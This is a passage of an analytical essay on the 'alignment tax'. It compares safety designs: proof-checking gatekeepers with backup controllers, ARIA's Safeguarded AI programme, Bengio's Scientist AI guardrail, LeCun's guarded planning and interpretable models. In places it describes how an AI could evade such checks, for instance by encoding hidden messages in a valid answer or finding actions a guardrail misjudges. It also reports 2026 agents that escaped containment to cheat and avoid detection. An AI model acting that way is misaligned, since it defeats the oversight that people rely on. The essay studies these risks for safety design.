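These decisions count against a strict reading of premise 3, in which developers never accept a disadvantage for safety. But the disadvantages were small. At the growth rate used above, developers gain an extra 20% of computation in about six weeks, and the pauses lasted weeks. A design that needed ten times the computation, or that could never act as an agent, would put a company at a much greater disadvantage. Rodriguez also recounts that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

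Pauses may also come to set companies back further than they do now. Today a company that stops for a month falls about a month behind. But Rodriguez considers a rival whose AI does all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running day and night. That rival might make several months' progress in the same month, and then progress faster still, so the same pause would leave a company much further behind. This may be why the companies now ask for common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards while praising competition for driving progress. OpenAI would hardly need its rivals to accept the same limits if caution didn't put it at a disadvantage.

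### Whether the tax could be negative

The 2024 essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* proposes that the properties that make an AI system aligned may also make it more capable. Developers would then adopt the safe method out of self-interest, and it would no longer matter whether premises 3 and 4 were true.

The essay's main evidence is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique from alignment research that all the leading companies adopted because it made their models more useful. GPT-4 is better behaved and far more helpful than the version that had only learned to continue text. The essay also cites a 2022 paper in which Anthropic found that alignment training improved the abilities of large models, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. If that pattern is general, the tax can fall as systems grow, contrary to what the argument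 from the bitter lesson predicts. The essay also interprets results from OpenAI's o1 model as a sign that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and ability.

Readers of the essay objected that it used the wrong comparison. GPT-4 competes with other finished products, and nobody would try to sell the raw model. To measure the tax, they said, the essay should have compared GPT-4 with a model trained the same way, except that human judges rewarded only helpfulness. One commenter expected that model to be at least as capable, and many users would prefer it because they complain about refusals. By this measure, human feedback is valuable, but the safety part of it still imposes a tax. Another reader pointed out that a company could often gain more capability by spending the same money elsewhere.

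A further objection is that the phrase "alignment tax" often conflates the effect of safety work on the usefulness of AI in general with the extra difficulty of building a safe powerful system rather than a dangerous one. Safety work can make AI more useful while that extra difficulty stays large, because a technique that improves every product also helps people who want to build the dangerous system. The essay's follow-up reply accepts this but still holds that such techniques are worth looking for. It is right that a safety method developers want for commercial reasons will spread faster than one they don't.

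All the essay's worked examples concern training. Training on human feedback changes a network's weights but not its architecture, so its success doesn't show whether systems built with readable parts, formal world models or fixed rules can compete. The essay suggests that designers might build something like human empathy into an architecture, so that the system automatically takes the interests of others into account, and that people might prefer to work with such a system. It gives no example of such a design outperforming an ordinary network trained with the same amount of computation.

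A negative tax on engineered structure is most plausible where customers are buying the assurance itself. A C-to-Rust translator that supplies a proof, for example, is a better product than one that doesn't. The benefit of a fixed limit is much less clear for a general assistant whose users mostly want it to do more. Cheap safety training also makes structural designs harder to sell, because they compete with models that already behave well most of the time. Customers must then pay for protection against the remaining failures, which may be rare and which tests may not have revealed.

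## Formal checks around a learned system

Guaranteed safe AI, the family of designs that Dalrymple and colleagues described in 2024, aims to rule out even rare failures by proof, without redesigning the learned system. The world model, the safety specification and the verifier are all outside the network.

A gatekeeper stands between the learned system and the world. When the system proposes an action, it or another AI must also produce a proof that the action is safe. The gatekeeper checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is valid. Finding such a proof can be extremely hard, but according to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. People therefore have to trust this short program, not the large network that found the proof.

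If this works, a developer could swap in a new network trained with ten times the computation and keep the same specification, world model and checker. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this reuse to lower the safety tax over time, whereas developers have to repeat thorough testing for every new system. Their design directly challenges the claim that safety structure makes a system gain less from computation. But the gatekeeper still limits what the network may do, so the system can't use a better network's plans unless they can be proved safe.

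The paper ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would give. The weakest world models are black-box simulators learned from data. Stronger ones are causal models that experts have fully checked, or models proven to follow from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of what people want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for a person to read. Designers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling a machine's sensors rigorously and the people around it loosely.

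### A power grid with a backup controller

Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, applied the design to electricity grids after a power cut hit Spain and Portugal that April. He was then running the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Grid operators can't tell exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable power is available. Britain's National Grid spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand. A learned controller could use batteries better and detect problems sooner, but a wrong decision could black out a region. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, which ARIA funds, reports that the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting AI control.

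Dalrymple wants engineers, with help from AI, to turn requirements such as a minimum voltage or power reserve into equations. The controller would then have to prove that its actions satisfy them. This is easier if a simpler controller is ready to take over, as in the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a conservative backup and uses a decision module to switch between them. Control engineers developed Simplex about 20 years before *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extended it to systems with many components.

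The switching rule depends on the distinction between admissible and recoverable states in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety limit. It is recoverable if the backup can keep the system within those limits from that state onward. Some admissible states aren't recoverable, because physical systems have inertia and the backup needs time to act.

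Suppose a learned controller manages a large battery that must never hold less than 20 megawatt-hours. If the backup controller takes over, it stops selling power and starts a gas plant. The plant takes ten minutes to start, and the world model predicts that the battery could lose up to 10 megawatt-hours in that time. So while the plant is off, the battery is recoverable only if it holds at least 30. It now holds 45, and the learned controller proposes to sell 12. That would leave 33, so the gatekeeper allows the sale. The controller then proposes to sell another 12, which would leave 21. That is above the limit, but if the backup then had to take over, the battery could fall to 11 before the plant started. The gatekeeper blocks the sale and hands control to the backup, which starts with 33 and ends with at least 23.

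The proof had to show only that the system could still recover after the learned controller's next step, not that the controller's overall strategy was sensible. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, makes this point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replying to critics who had complained that any trustworthy guarantee would cover only a short period. She writes that with a backup in place, the check may need to look only about two time steps ahead.

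Engineers disagree about whether the backup needs a proof in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an approach that heavily verifies the backup, the monitor and the switching logic so that everything else can stay unverified. Other engineers assume nothing about the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks made while the system runs can replace the advance proof. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions, even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands. The backup can therefore be a learned system too, so people have even less to build by hand.

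### Why an overcautious model can be enough

In the battery example, 10 megawatt-hours is an upper limit on the loss. If the battery loses only 6, the guarantee still holds, and the gatekeeper steps in earlier than it had to. If the battery could lose 14, the guarantee is false. The model is therefore safe to rely on as long as it doesn't understate the uncertainty.

The verifier proves that the specification holds for every behaviour the world model allows. If the real system's behaviour is among them, the specification holds for the real system too, even if the model also allows many impossible behaviours. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation. Its claims have to be true, but they don't have to be exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be accurate without predicting the temperature.

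Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour the same way. An accurate and readable model of a person is probably infeasible, so the world model would list a range of things the person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the proof would have to cover all of them.

The model may still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a case in which the chance of a modelling error is at most ε at each step. A plan that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model will then meet it in reality with a probability of at least

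(1 − ε)^n.

A controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. If ε is one in 1,000, the guarantee covers a full day with a probability of only about 75%. If ε is one in 100,000, the probability is 99.7%. The paper therefore suggests approving a system for a limited time, then switching to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of ε, and events that nobody has imagined are the hardest to include in that estimate.

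Caution also reduces performance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that the learned controller's freedom depends on how closely engineers can estimate the region from which the backup is certain to recover. They enlarge this region by calculating it for the current situation while a robot is moving, and by switching among several backups. Without a good model, the region shrinks. A gatekeeper would then have to guard against so many possible outcomes that it would block almost every action, and the alignment tax would be the useful actions that the system was never allowed to carry out.

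### The reply to the bitter lesson

Ammann reads the bitter lesson as an argument against hard-coded heuristics and in favour of methods that scale well across many processors, such as learning and search. Guaranteed safe AI uses both, with learned systems helping to write world models and AI searching for proofs, so on her account more computation should make it more practical.

The programme's founding plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), had already quoted Sutton's essay against the idea that people could hard-code a language for describing the world. Dalrymple wanted people to design only a general framework that could hold many kinds of mathematical model. AI systems would help experts fill it in, and people could read and correct the results. Lenat's team, by contrast, had entered Cyc's knowledge by hand.

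The reply is convincing for proofs. As in chess, exact rules determine whether a program searching for a proof has succeeded, so it can practise for as long as it has computer time. World models have no such test. A checker can confirm that a proof about the battery is valid, but only evidence from the grid can show that the battery never loses more than 10 megawatt-hours in ten minutes. Ammann doesn't want AI to write world models unsupervised either, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could then undermine the guarantee. Human experts are supposed to audit the finished model. Cheaper computation won't speed up their reading, so the audit is the part of the design most exposed to the bitter lesson.

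### Objections to the model and the specification

Two critics focus on this weak point. Andrew Dickson, whom Ammann quotes at length, gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Formal methods guaranteed that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the rover would land safely, since a defective transistor could still have ruined the landing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, makes the point more generally in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

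Ammann replies that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that building a formal model at least means writing them down where others can inspect them. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to the backup when they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitors are an excellent idea but says they would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That goes too far, since engineers fit safety valves to boilers whose strength they have calculated. But "guarantee" is too strong a word for a proof about a model, and a monitor helps only if the divergence shows up before the damage is done.

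The critics' favourite example is a machine that makes DNA and can prove that its products are harmless. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would take a simulation of an entire human body. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann suggests a much narrower check, which compares each protein a virus could make with each protein on the surface of human cells and rejects anything that might let the virus in. The check would also block some helpful gene therapies, and she admits that the wider defence system she would build on it is beyond current capabilities. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied that he meant the machine only to enforce a list of approved sequences, drawn up by something like a biosafety board. His version is far more practical, but the proof would show only that the machine keeps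 to the list, and the scientific judgment would be left to the board.

A very capable AI might also hide something harmful in an answer that passes the check, such as a message encoded in its choice among many correct programs. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information. Few practical tasks have a single correct answer, so she also offers a weaker version that limits how much choice the AI has.

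Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs. He thinks the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling and specification, and that AI able to do that work may be too dangerous by the time it arrives. Ammann expects assistants for mathematical modelling to develop much as coding assistants did. They could suggest changes to a model, point out contradictions and produce surprising cases that expose a gap in the specification. This is plausible for a power grid, whose components people designed and can measure, but much less plausible for a chatbot, because a rule against harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a model of what each reader might do with the answer. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots and recommends it for fields with a solid scientific basis and no chaotic dynamics.

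Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates of formal checks talk about closed, well-understood domains when they defend the approach as feasible, and about general AI when they argue that it is important. He also doubts that hand-checked software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so no proof would cover some risky uses. Omohundro replied that nobody needs to give up machine learning. An AI could run any computation, provided that it returned both a solution and a proof, and he claimed that this would work for any problem people want solved. But someone who wants a tactful letter to a grieving friend can't state the problem formally. Another reader asked Ammann what share of economically valuable work would qualify.

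In his founding plan, Dalrymple hoped that guaranteed systems could make it safe to release superhuman AI within 15 years, and deliver more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime. Using a simplified model of the choice facing the leading powers, he argued that this could be enough for them to agree to wait. A design that delivers 5% of the value, or even the 20% he used to illustrate success, won't beat unconstrained AI in an open market. The plan therefore depended on an agreement to hold back, which guaranteed systems would make easier to keep by reducing how much value the powers gave up.

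### What proof costs

The standard example of how much work verification takes is seL4, a microkernel (a small operating system core that controls access to the processor and memory). Its developers completed the main proof, which covered about 8,700 lines of C code, in 2009. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including work on tools and methods that others could reuse. At that rate, verifying a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

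The work did improve security. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan for the ARIA programme published in May 2026, describes DARPA's HACMS programme, in which verified components such as seL4 held up under sustained attack by expert testers, in systems that included a manned helicopter. But Ammann adds that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, so the estimate for a million lines may be too low.

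Writing software now takes much less human work. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit by itself. The testers estimated that human engineers would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. The test covered writing code but not proving it correct, and Ammann wants to close the gap between the two.

AI is well suited to searching for proofs, because a checker will catch an invalid proof whoever wrote it. In ordinary programming, an AI rewarded for passing tests may learn to write code that works only on the tested cases. A proof has to cover every case, which makes cheating much harder. Progress was already fast before 2026. According to Ammann's earlier reply, success on one set of formal competition problems rose from 26% to 63% in a year. But competition problems come with an exact statement of what to prove, whereas for old software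 somebody first has to work out what the code was supposed to do, and then keep the proof up to date as the code changes.

In 2026 it was still an open question whether AI had reduced the effort of verification enough to make it practical for large systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes one of that year's funding calls as a test of the hypothesis that AI can make highly secure, formally verified defences practical at scale. A further call opened on 4 September. Teams will build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each finished system. The results could show how much less effort verification takes than it did for seL4, and how much human labour it still needs.

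### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA initially had a larger ambition for the programme, which it backed with £59 million. Dalrymple designed the three main parts to refute particular objections. The first would build a language and tools for specifying safety, to show that this can be done in the real world. The second would train AI systems to meet such specifications, to answer the objection that these systems could never be economically competitive. The third would deploy a system with safety guarantees in a real organisation, to show that somebody would use it.

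The machine-learning part was the most direct test of whether this kind of safe design can compete. ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single non-profit. Dalrymple wanted the non-profit to train a controller for an important complex system, at least in simulation, with provable limits on risk. The controller would have to beat uncertified ones on performance and resilience.

In June 2025 Dalrymple still expected to make the award that autumn, but ARIA cancelled it in November. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected, and that he now expected many of the abilities the programme needed "to come online soon by default". A team dedicated to developing them therefore seemed much less valuable. He had told colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every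 applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed.

ARIA then decided against a second round of funding for physical applications such as energy grids, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page as of June 2026. It explained that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can put a gatekeeper in front of it, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without one.

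Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. Her revised plan moved the £18 million into the tools, which are meant to let many AI agents write and check proofs in parallel and to help people review the specifications. She wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become "less likely", and that the programme would focus on making society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity. In the November interview, Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send signals over the open internet. Controllers with a verified backup are still planned for later.

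This looks like an example of the bitter lesson. ARIA was about to pay specialists to adapt AI models to one workflow, but general models improved so quickly that the work looked unnecessary before it began. The programme also stopped assuming that powerful AI would act only through gatekeepers, and turned to protecting people from AI that others will deploy without gatekeepers.

Dalrymple describes the change as a way to benefit from AI companies' progress. If those companies train their next models on ARIA's open-source tools, the models will get better at proving things, which will make the tools more useful. The checker stays the same whichever company's model is ahead. His account is the better one for proof search, because ARIA gave up only its own supplier of AI and can now use other companies' models.

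ARIA's retreat from gatekeepers is a concession, but the reasons it gave were the speed of AI progress, the spread of open models and the poor prospects for agreement. It did not report that certified controllers had performed worse than ordinary ones. The cancelled work was supposed to make that comparison, so the alignment tax on this design is still largely unknown. Building a verified firewall won't measure that tax, because a firewall competes with other firewalls and not with a general-purpose AI agent.

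## Learned systems that predict or plan within fixed limits

Guaranteed safe AI relies on human experts to audit its world model. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who both won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, would let a network learn the world model from data instead. They disagree about what should keep such a system safe. Bengio proposes a system that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals. LeCun's system pursues goals but must plan within limits its designers set.

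### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed the first of these designs, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They attribute the danger of advanced AI to combining great ability with agency, which means acting on the world to achieve goals. A language model learns to imitate people, who sometimes deceive others and protect themselves, and is then rewarded in further training for answers that please its raters. A Scientist AI would learn to explain such behaviour without copying it. People could use it for research, as a guardrail that checks the actions of AI agents, and to work out more safely how to build still more powerful AI.

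In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how LawZero would train it. Software first goes through the training data and records measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts, and everything else as something that somebody said. The system can then learn from a false claim without treating it as true. For example, the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes the statement that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025.

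Next, the system has to explain the records. Whenever someone makes a claim, the system must consider the possibility that they made it because it is true. Suppose three newspapers report a flood in the same town. A real flood would explain all three reports, but without one the system needs some other reason for each. Explaining records this way trains the network to estimate what is true, even on subjects where it has few verified facts. For harder questions, a learned component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch. The predictor estimates how likely each one is and combines the results.

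Training moves the network's answers towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of starting assumptions and all the data. The developers must never reward or select a version of the network because of what happened after people acted on its answers. Bengio and his co-authors call this consequence invariance. Without it, a system that forecasts elections could score well by publishing forecasts that help the predicted winner. LawZero's predictor would train on a fixed dataset that its own answers can't have influenced. If its answers later affect the world, developers may include the results only in the data for a new training run.

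According to the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI would become both safer and more accurate with more computation, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the network closer to it. This responds directly to the claim that safety structure reduces what a system gains from computation, since people design the target and the labels but don't limit the network's size. However, the response only compares a small Scientist AI with a large one. A developer also needs to know how much more computation Scientist AI would need to match an ordinary language model.

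Neither theory can supply that number, because the 2026 paper's accuracy claims hold only as data and computation grow without limit. The design looks expensive to build because the predictor isn't supposed to start from an existing language model, so a developer couldn't reuse the most expensive part of its earlier work. Averaging over many proposed explanations also takes longer than giving one answer. The 2026 paper suggests an experiment in which an existing language model is fine-tuned on relabelled data, which could provide an early comparison at much lower cost.

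### What LawZero has shown

LawZero's main result so far is a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the risk of some specified harm above a limit the designers have chosen. The theorem states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised networks are grouped by how much their answers differ from the ideal ones. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 1,000.

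The argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. For 100 healthy users to be harmed, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, only one in 10^20,000 makes all 10,000. They expect C to be small too, because consequence invariance removes any reward for causing the harm.

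The result in that illustration depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. The paper partly acknowledges this when it says the theorem doesn't need the assumption. Neural networks often repeat the same mistake across similar cases. If a predictor underestimates the harm of flattery, it could misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason, and the share of dangerous predictors would then be one in 100. The true figure could be anywhere between these extremes. Nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar accuracy, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

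The theorem also doesn't cover harms from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or questions written to fool the predictor. The first step of training, sorting the data, is specified only as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accurately describes the work as a mathematical framework. It gives reasons to expect that such a predictor would be safe, but no evidence that one can compete.

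LawZero can't yet afford a direct comparison with the leading models. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts its initial funding at $30 million, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts it at $40 million. Even the higher figure is under a tenth of the estimated computing cost of one leading training run. Bengio plans to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components of the system.

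### Planning under guardrails

LeCun has long wanted AI systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" (LeCun, 2024, Harvard lecture slides). After leaving Meta in November 2025, he started AMI Labs to develop what he calls objective-driven AI. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) contrasts it with agents built on language models, which he says choose an action directly from the current situation and can't predict its effects. His system would instead predict the results of many possible actions and search for the best sequence.

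The search minimises a total cost. A task cost measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal, and guardrail costs penalise unsafe states at each step. Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a hot pan to a table. The direct route takes four seconds but passes within a metre of a child, and the other route avoids the child but takes seven. If each second adds one point and the guardrail adds 100 for coming within a metre of a person, the routes total 104 and 7, so the robot takes the longer one. If its owner widens the limit to two metres, the robot can follow the new limit immediately, without retraining. LeCun would apply the same method at several levels. For a trip to Paris, a higher level would set the subgoal of reaching the airport, and a lower level would work out how to find a taxi.

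This system is an agent, the word LeCun uses for AMI's systems. It also relies on the two methods that Sutton thought could scale without limit, using learning to build the world model and search to plan. People write only the cost functions, but a guardrail works only if the world model represents what the guardrail is supposed to measure. LeCun's preferred architecture, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of the future and leaves out details that it can't predict or doesn't need. If the summary is vague about where the child is, the robot may never trigger the guardrail's penalty.

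Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports a proof by LeCun and two colleagues that one version of JEPA recovers the true variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and speed, if the variables follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the training data cover the possible states evenly. They then trained it on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. The learned variables accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles when the arm had moved through its possible positions evenly, but never more than 50% when the arm had been pursuing a goal.

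The second result is a problem for an agent that learns on the job, because it will mostly visit places that help it complete its tasks. Its world model could become unreliable in the rare situations where a guardrail matters most. Developers might fix this by having the robot explore deliberately, but that would take time and could cause accidents. In a second preprint, also covered by Tech Times, LeCun's group found that current world models are brittle.

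More computation could make the problem worse. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a small ambiguity in safety instructions can grow into a serious failure when a system has more computation for planning. A better search finds more plans that score well on the task, including some that look safe only because the world model or the guardrails are wrong. LeCun's design can get safer with scale only if the world model and the guardrails improve faster than the planner's ability to find their mistakes.

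The commercial evidence is still early. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, before it had a product or a research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Three months earlier, LeCun and some of AMI's future engineers had released VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that reportedly matched the best two-billion-parameter models at understanding images, with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. This hints that the architecture may not need much extra compute, though only at a small scale. LeCun's slides also present robots that plan with a JEPA model trained on a million hours of video. These results concern the quality of the world model and don't test whether guardrail costs prevent accidents.

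AMI isn't in a hurry to sell anything. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has said the project "starts with fundamental research", according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, reports that in September an AMI vice-president still described a "research and building phase". LeCun has suggested industrial uses, such as modelling a jet engine with more than 1,000 sensors. In that market his design would compete with conventional control software before it competed with language models.

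### Why tools might turn into agents

Scientist AI has to overcome an older objection that LeCun's design avoids. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that customers and developers will abandon AI systems that only give advice. Gwern's example of such a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one but, unlike an agent, does not drive the car.

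Part of the argument is that people slow decisions down. If they account for half the time a trading firm takes to make each decision, better software can at most double the firm's speed. People may eventually make the results worse as well. Gwern writes that in chess tournaments where people and programs played as teams, human mistakes were increasingly deciding games by about 2007. Most customers also want a result rather than help reaching it, as with a traveller who asks for directions but would usually prefer simply to arrive.

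Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which examples to study, run experiments to settle questions, and spend longer on difficult problems. He reasons that because an agent can choose not to act, the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps. That is true of the best possible systems, but a company has a limited budget, and training a system to predict a fixed body of text has proved a very compute-efficient way to give it knowledge. Some critics of the essay therefore expect large predictors to do most of the reasoning, even inside agents.

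Bengio's design can use much of what Gwern describes. A network can learn which part of its input to focus on, or how long to work on a question, without anyone rewarding it for its effects on the world. The 2025 proposal would also use the predictor's probabilities to choose informative experiments, which it says removes the need for a reinforcement learning agent in scientific discovery. But the predictor can't learn directly from the results of its own actions during training, as a coding agent does when developers reward it for programs that work. If such practice is now the most efficient way to gain ability, Scientist AI will fall behind on the tasks where practice matters most.

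Bengio largely agrees with Gwern on the economic argument. He acknowledges that most leading companies are betting on autonomous agents because they expect quick profits and lower costs, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). He also says his technical proposal needs strong governance alongside it. His design allows an agent to be built around the predictor. Ordinary code that people can inspect would propose actions and call on tools, and the predictor would estimate the consequences of those actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor forecasts the patch's likely effects, and separate checks and operating controls add protection.

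Today's market supports Gwern's forecast about demand. Companies took language models that could only continue text and trained them to carry out long tasks. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It) attributes this to what users want and what makes business sense. Neither microscope AI nor a system that only gives advice can do the large volume of routine work that agents do. Scientific forecasting could still be a valuable business, but a much smaller one.

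Gwern allowed for an exception if agents turned out to be considerably worse than tools. The incidents of 2026 came closer to meeting that condition than any before them. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. Companies responded with pauses and more monitoring, but kept agents as their main product. The market has therefore made it hard for Bengio's research tool to compete, but has created a use for his guardrail, which makes money only if people keep building agents.

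### How capable a guardrail has to be

Bengio's guardrail compares the predicted risk of harm if the system releases an answer or takes an action with the risk if it does nothing. It measures the increase in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the harm occurs. If the risk is 0.1% when the system does nothing and 0.2% when it acts, the odds roughly double and the log-odds rise by about 0.69. The guardrail blocks the action if the designers set the threshold at 0.5.

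Small increases in risk can add up even when each action stays within the limit. If a task takes 100 actions and each raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05, together they could raise the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds by almost 150. The 2026 paper leaves the builders of each system to work out how limits on single actions add up to a limit on the whole task. They could give the agent a total risk budget, though an agent on a long job might use it up and have to stop.

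This check can be automatic, so it avoids the delay that Gwern associated with human approval. The computation the check needs depends on how capable the guardrail must be. Bengio told the Guardian, as TRT World reports, that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. A less capable guardrail would face the same dilemma as the managers in Christiano's particle accelerator example. If it reports its uncertainty accurately, it will block good plans that it can't evaluate, and if it doesn't, it may approve a plan whose danger it can't detect.

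Some tasks need only a simple check. A short program can check a proof, and a simple rule can stop an agent from deleting backups, whatever reason the agent gives. But a guardrail needs ability close to the agent's when the harm depends on a long chain of events, such as how people will react to a message or what an attacker could do with a piece of code. Customers are also likely to want the most capable agents for these harder tasks.

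A company that trained a guardrail as large as its agent from the same budget would have about half as much computation for the agent. With computation growing fivefold a year, that puts the agent about five months behind. Several companies could share one guardrail and divide the cost, but they would need a new one whenever agents improved substantially, whereas a proof checker can stay the same for years. Running the guardrail also costs money. If it examines five kinds of harm, makes two forecasts for each and averages ten explanations per forecast, it performs 100 evaluations for every action. Even if each evaluation takes only 1% of the computation the agent used to choose the action, the check doubles the running cost. OpenAI's new monitoring reportedly adds about 20% to the running cost.

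A guardrail as capable as the agent might still fail if the agent is looking for ways around it. Developers who train an agent to get its actions approved also give it practice at finding unsafe actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe. Bengio and his colleagues expect their design to resist some tricks, because it would treat an instruction hidden in a document as something its author wrote rather than as a command. But their safety theorem excludes questions designed to fool the predictor, and a guardrail for a deceptive agent would constantly have to answer such questions.

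## Models built to be interpretable, and what that costs

A guardrail evaluates an agent by the actions it proposes. If people could read the agent's own computation, they could look for deception there, but ordinary training makes that computation very hard to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. Many researchers try to close it by studying finished networks. Others change the architecture or the training so that people can read the network from the start. This second approach risks an alignment tax because it changes the product itself.

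### Rudin's claim

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her evidence came mostly from tables in which each column has a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of past offences. She wrote that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on such data once the columns have been carefully prepared.

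Rudin's best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that has a secret formula and can take in more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm Rudin helped develop produced three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. The rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three past offences.

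Rudin also gave a general reason to expect such results. Many different models usually fit the same data almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to read.

This argument is much weaker for language. A language model starts from fragments of text, with no column marking whether the speaker is being sarcastic, so it has to discover such features itself, in enormous numbers. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites a report of as many as 34 million interpretable features in one version of Anthropic's Claude. There may be many networks that predict text equally well, but none short enough for a person to follow. This would be expected if Sutton is right that the contents of minds are too complex to describe simply. Rudin claimed only that the trade-off isn't inevitable, so a readable language model might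 still match an opaque one, but her three rules are little evidence that it will.

### Predictions that pass through named concepts

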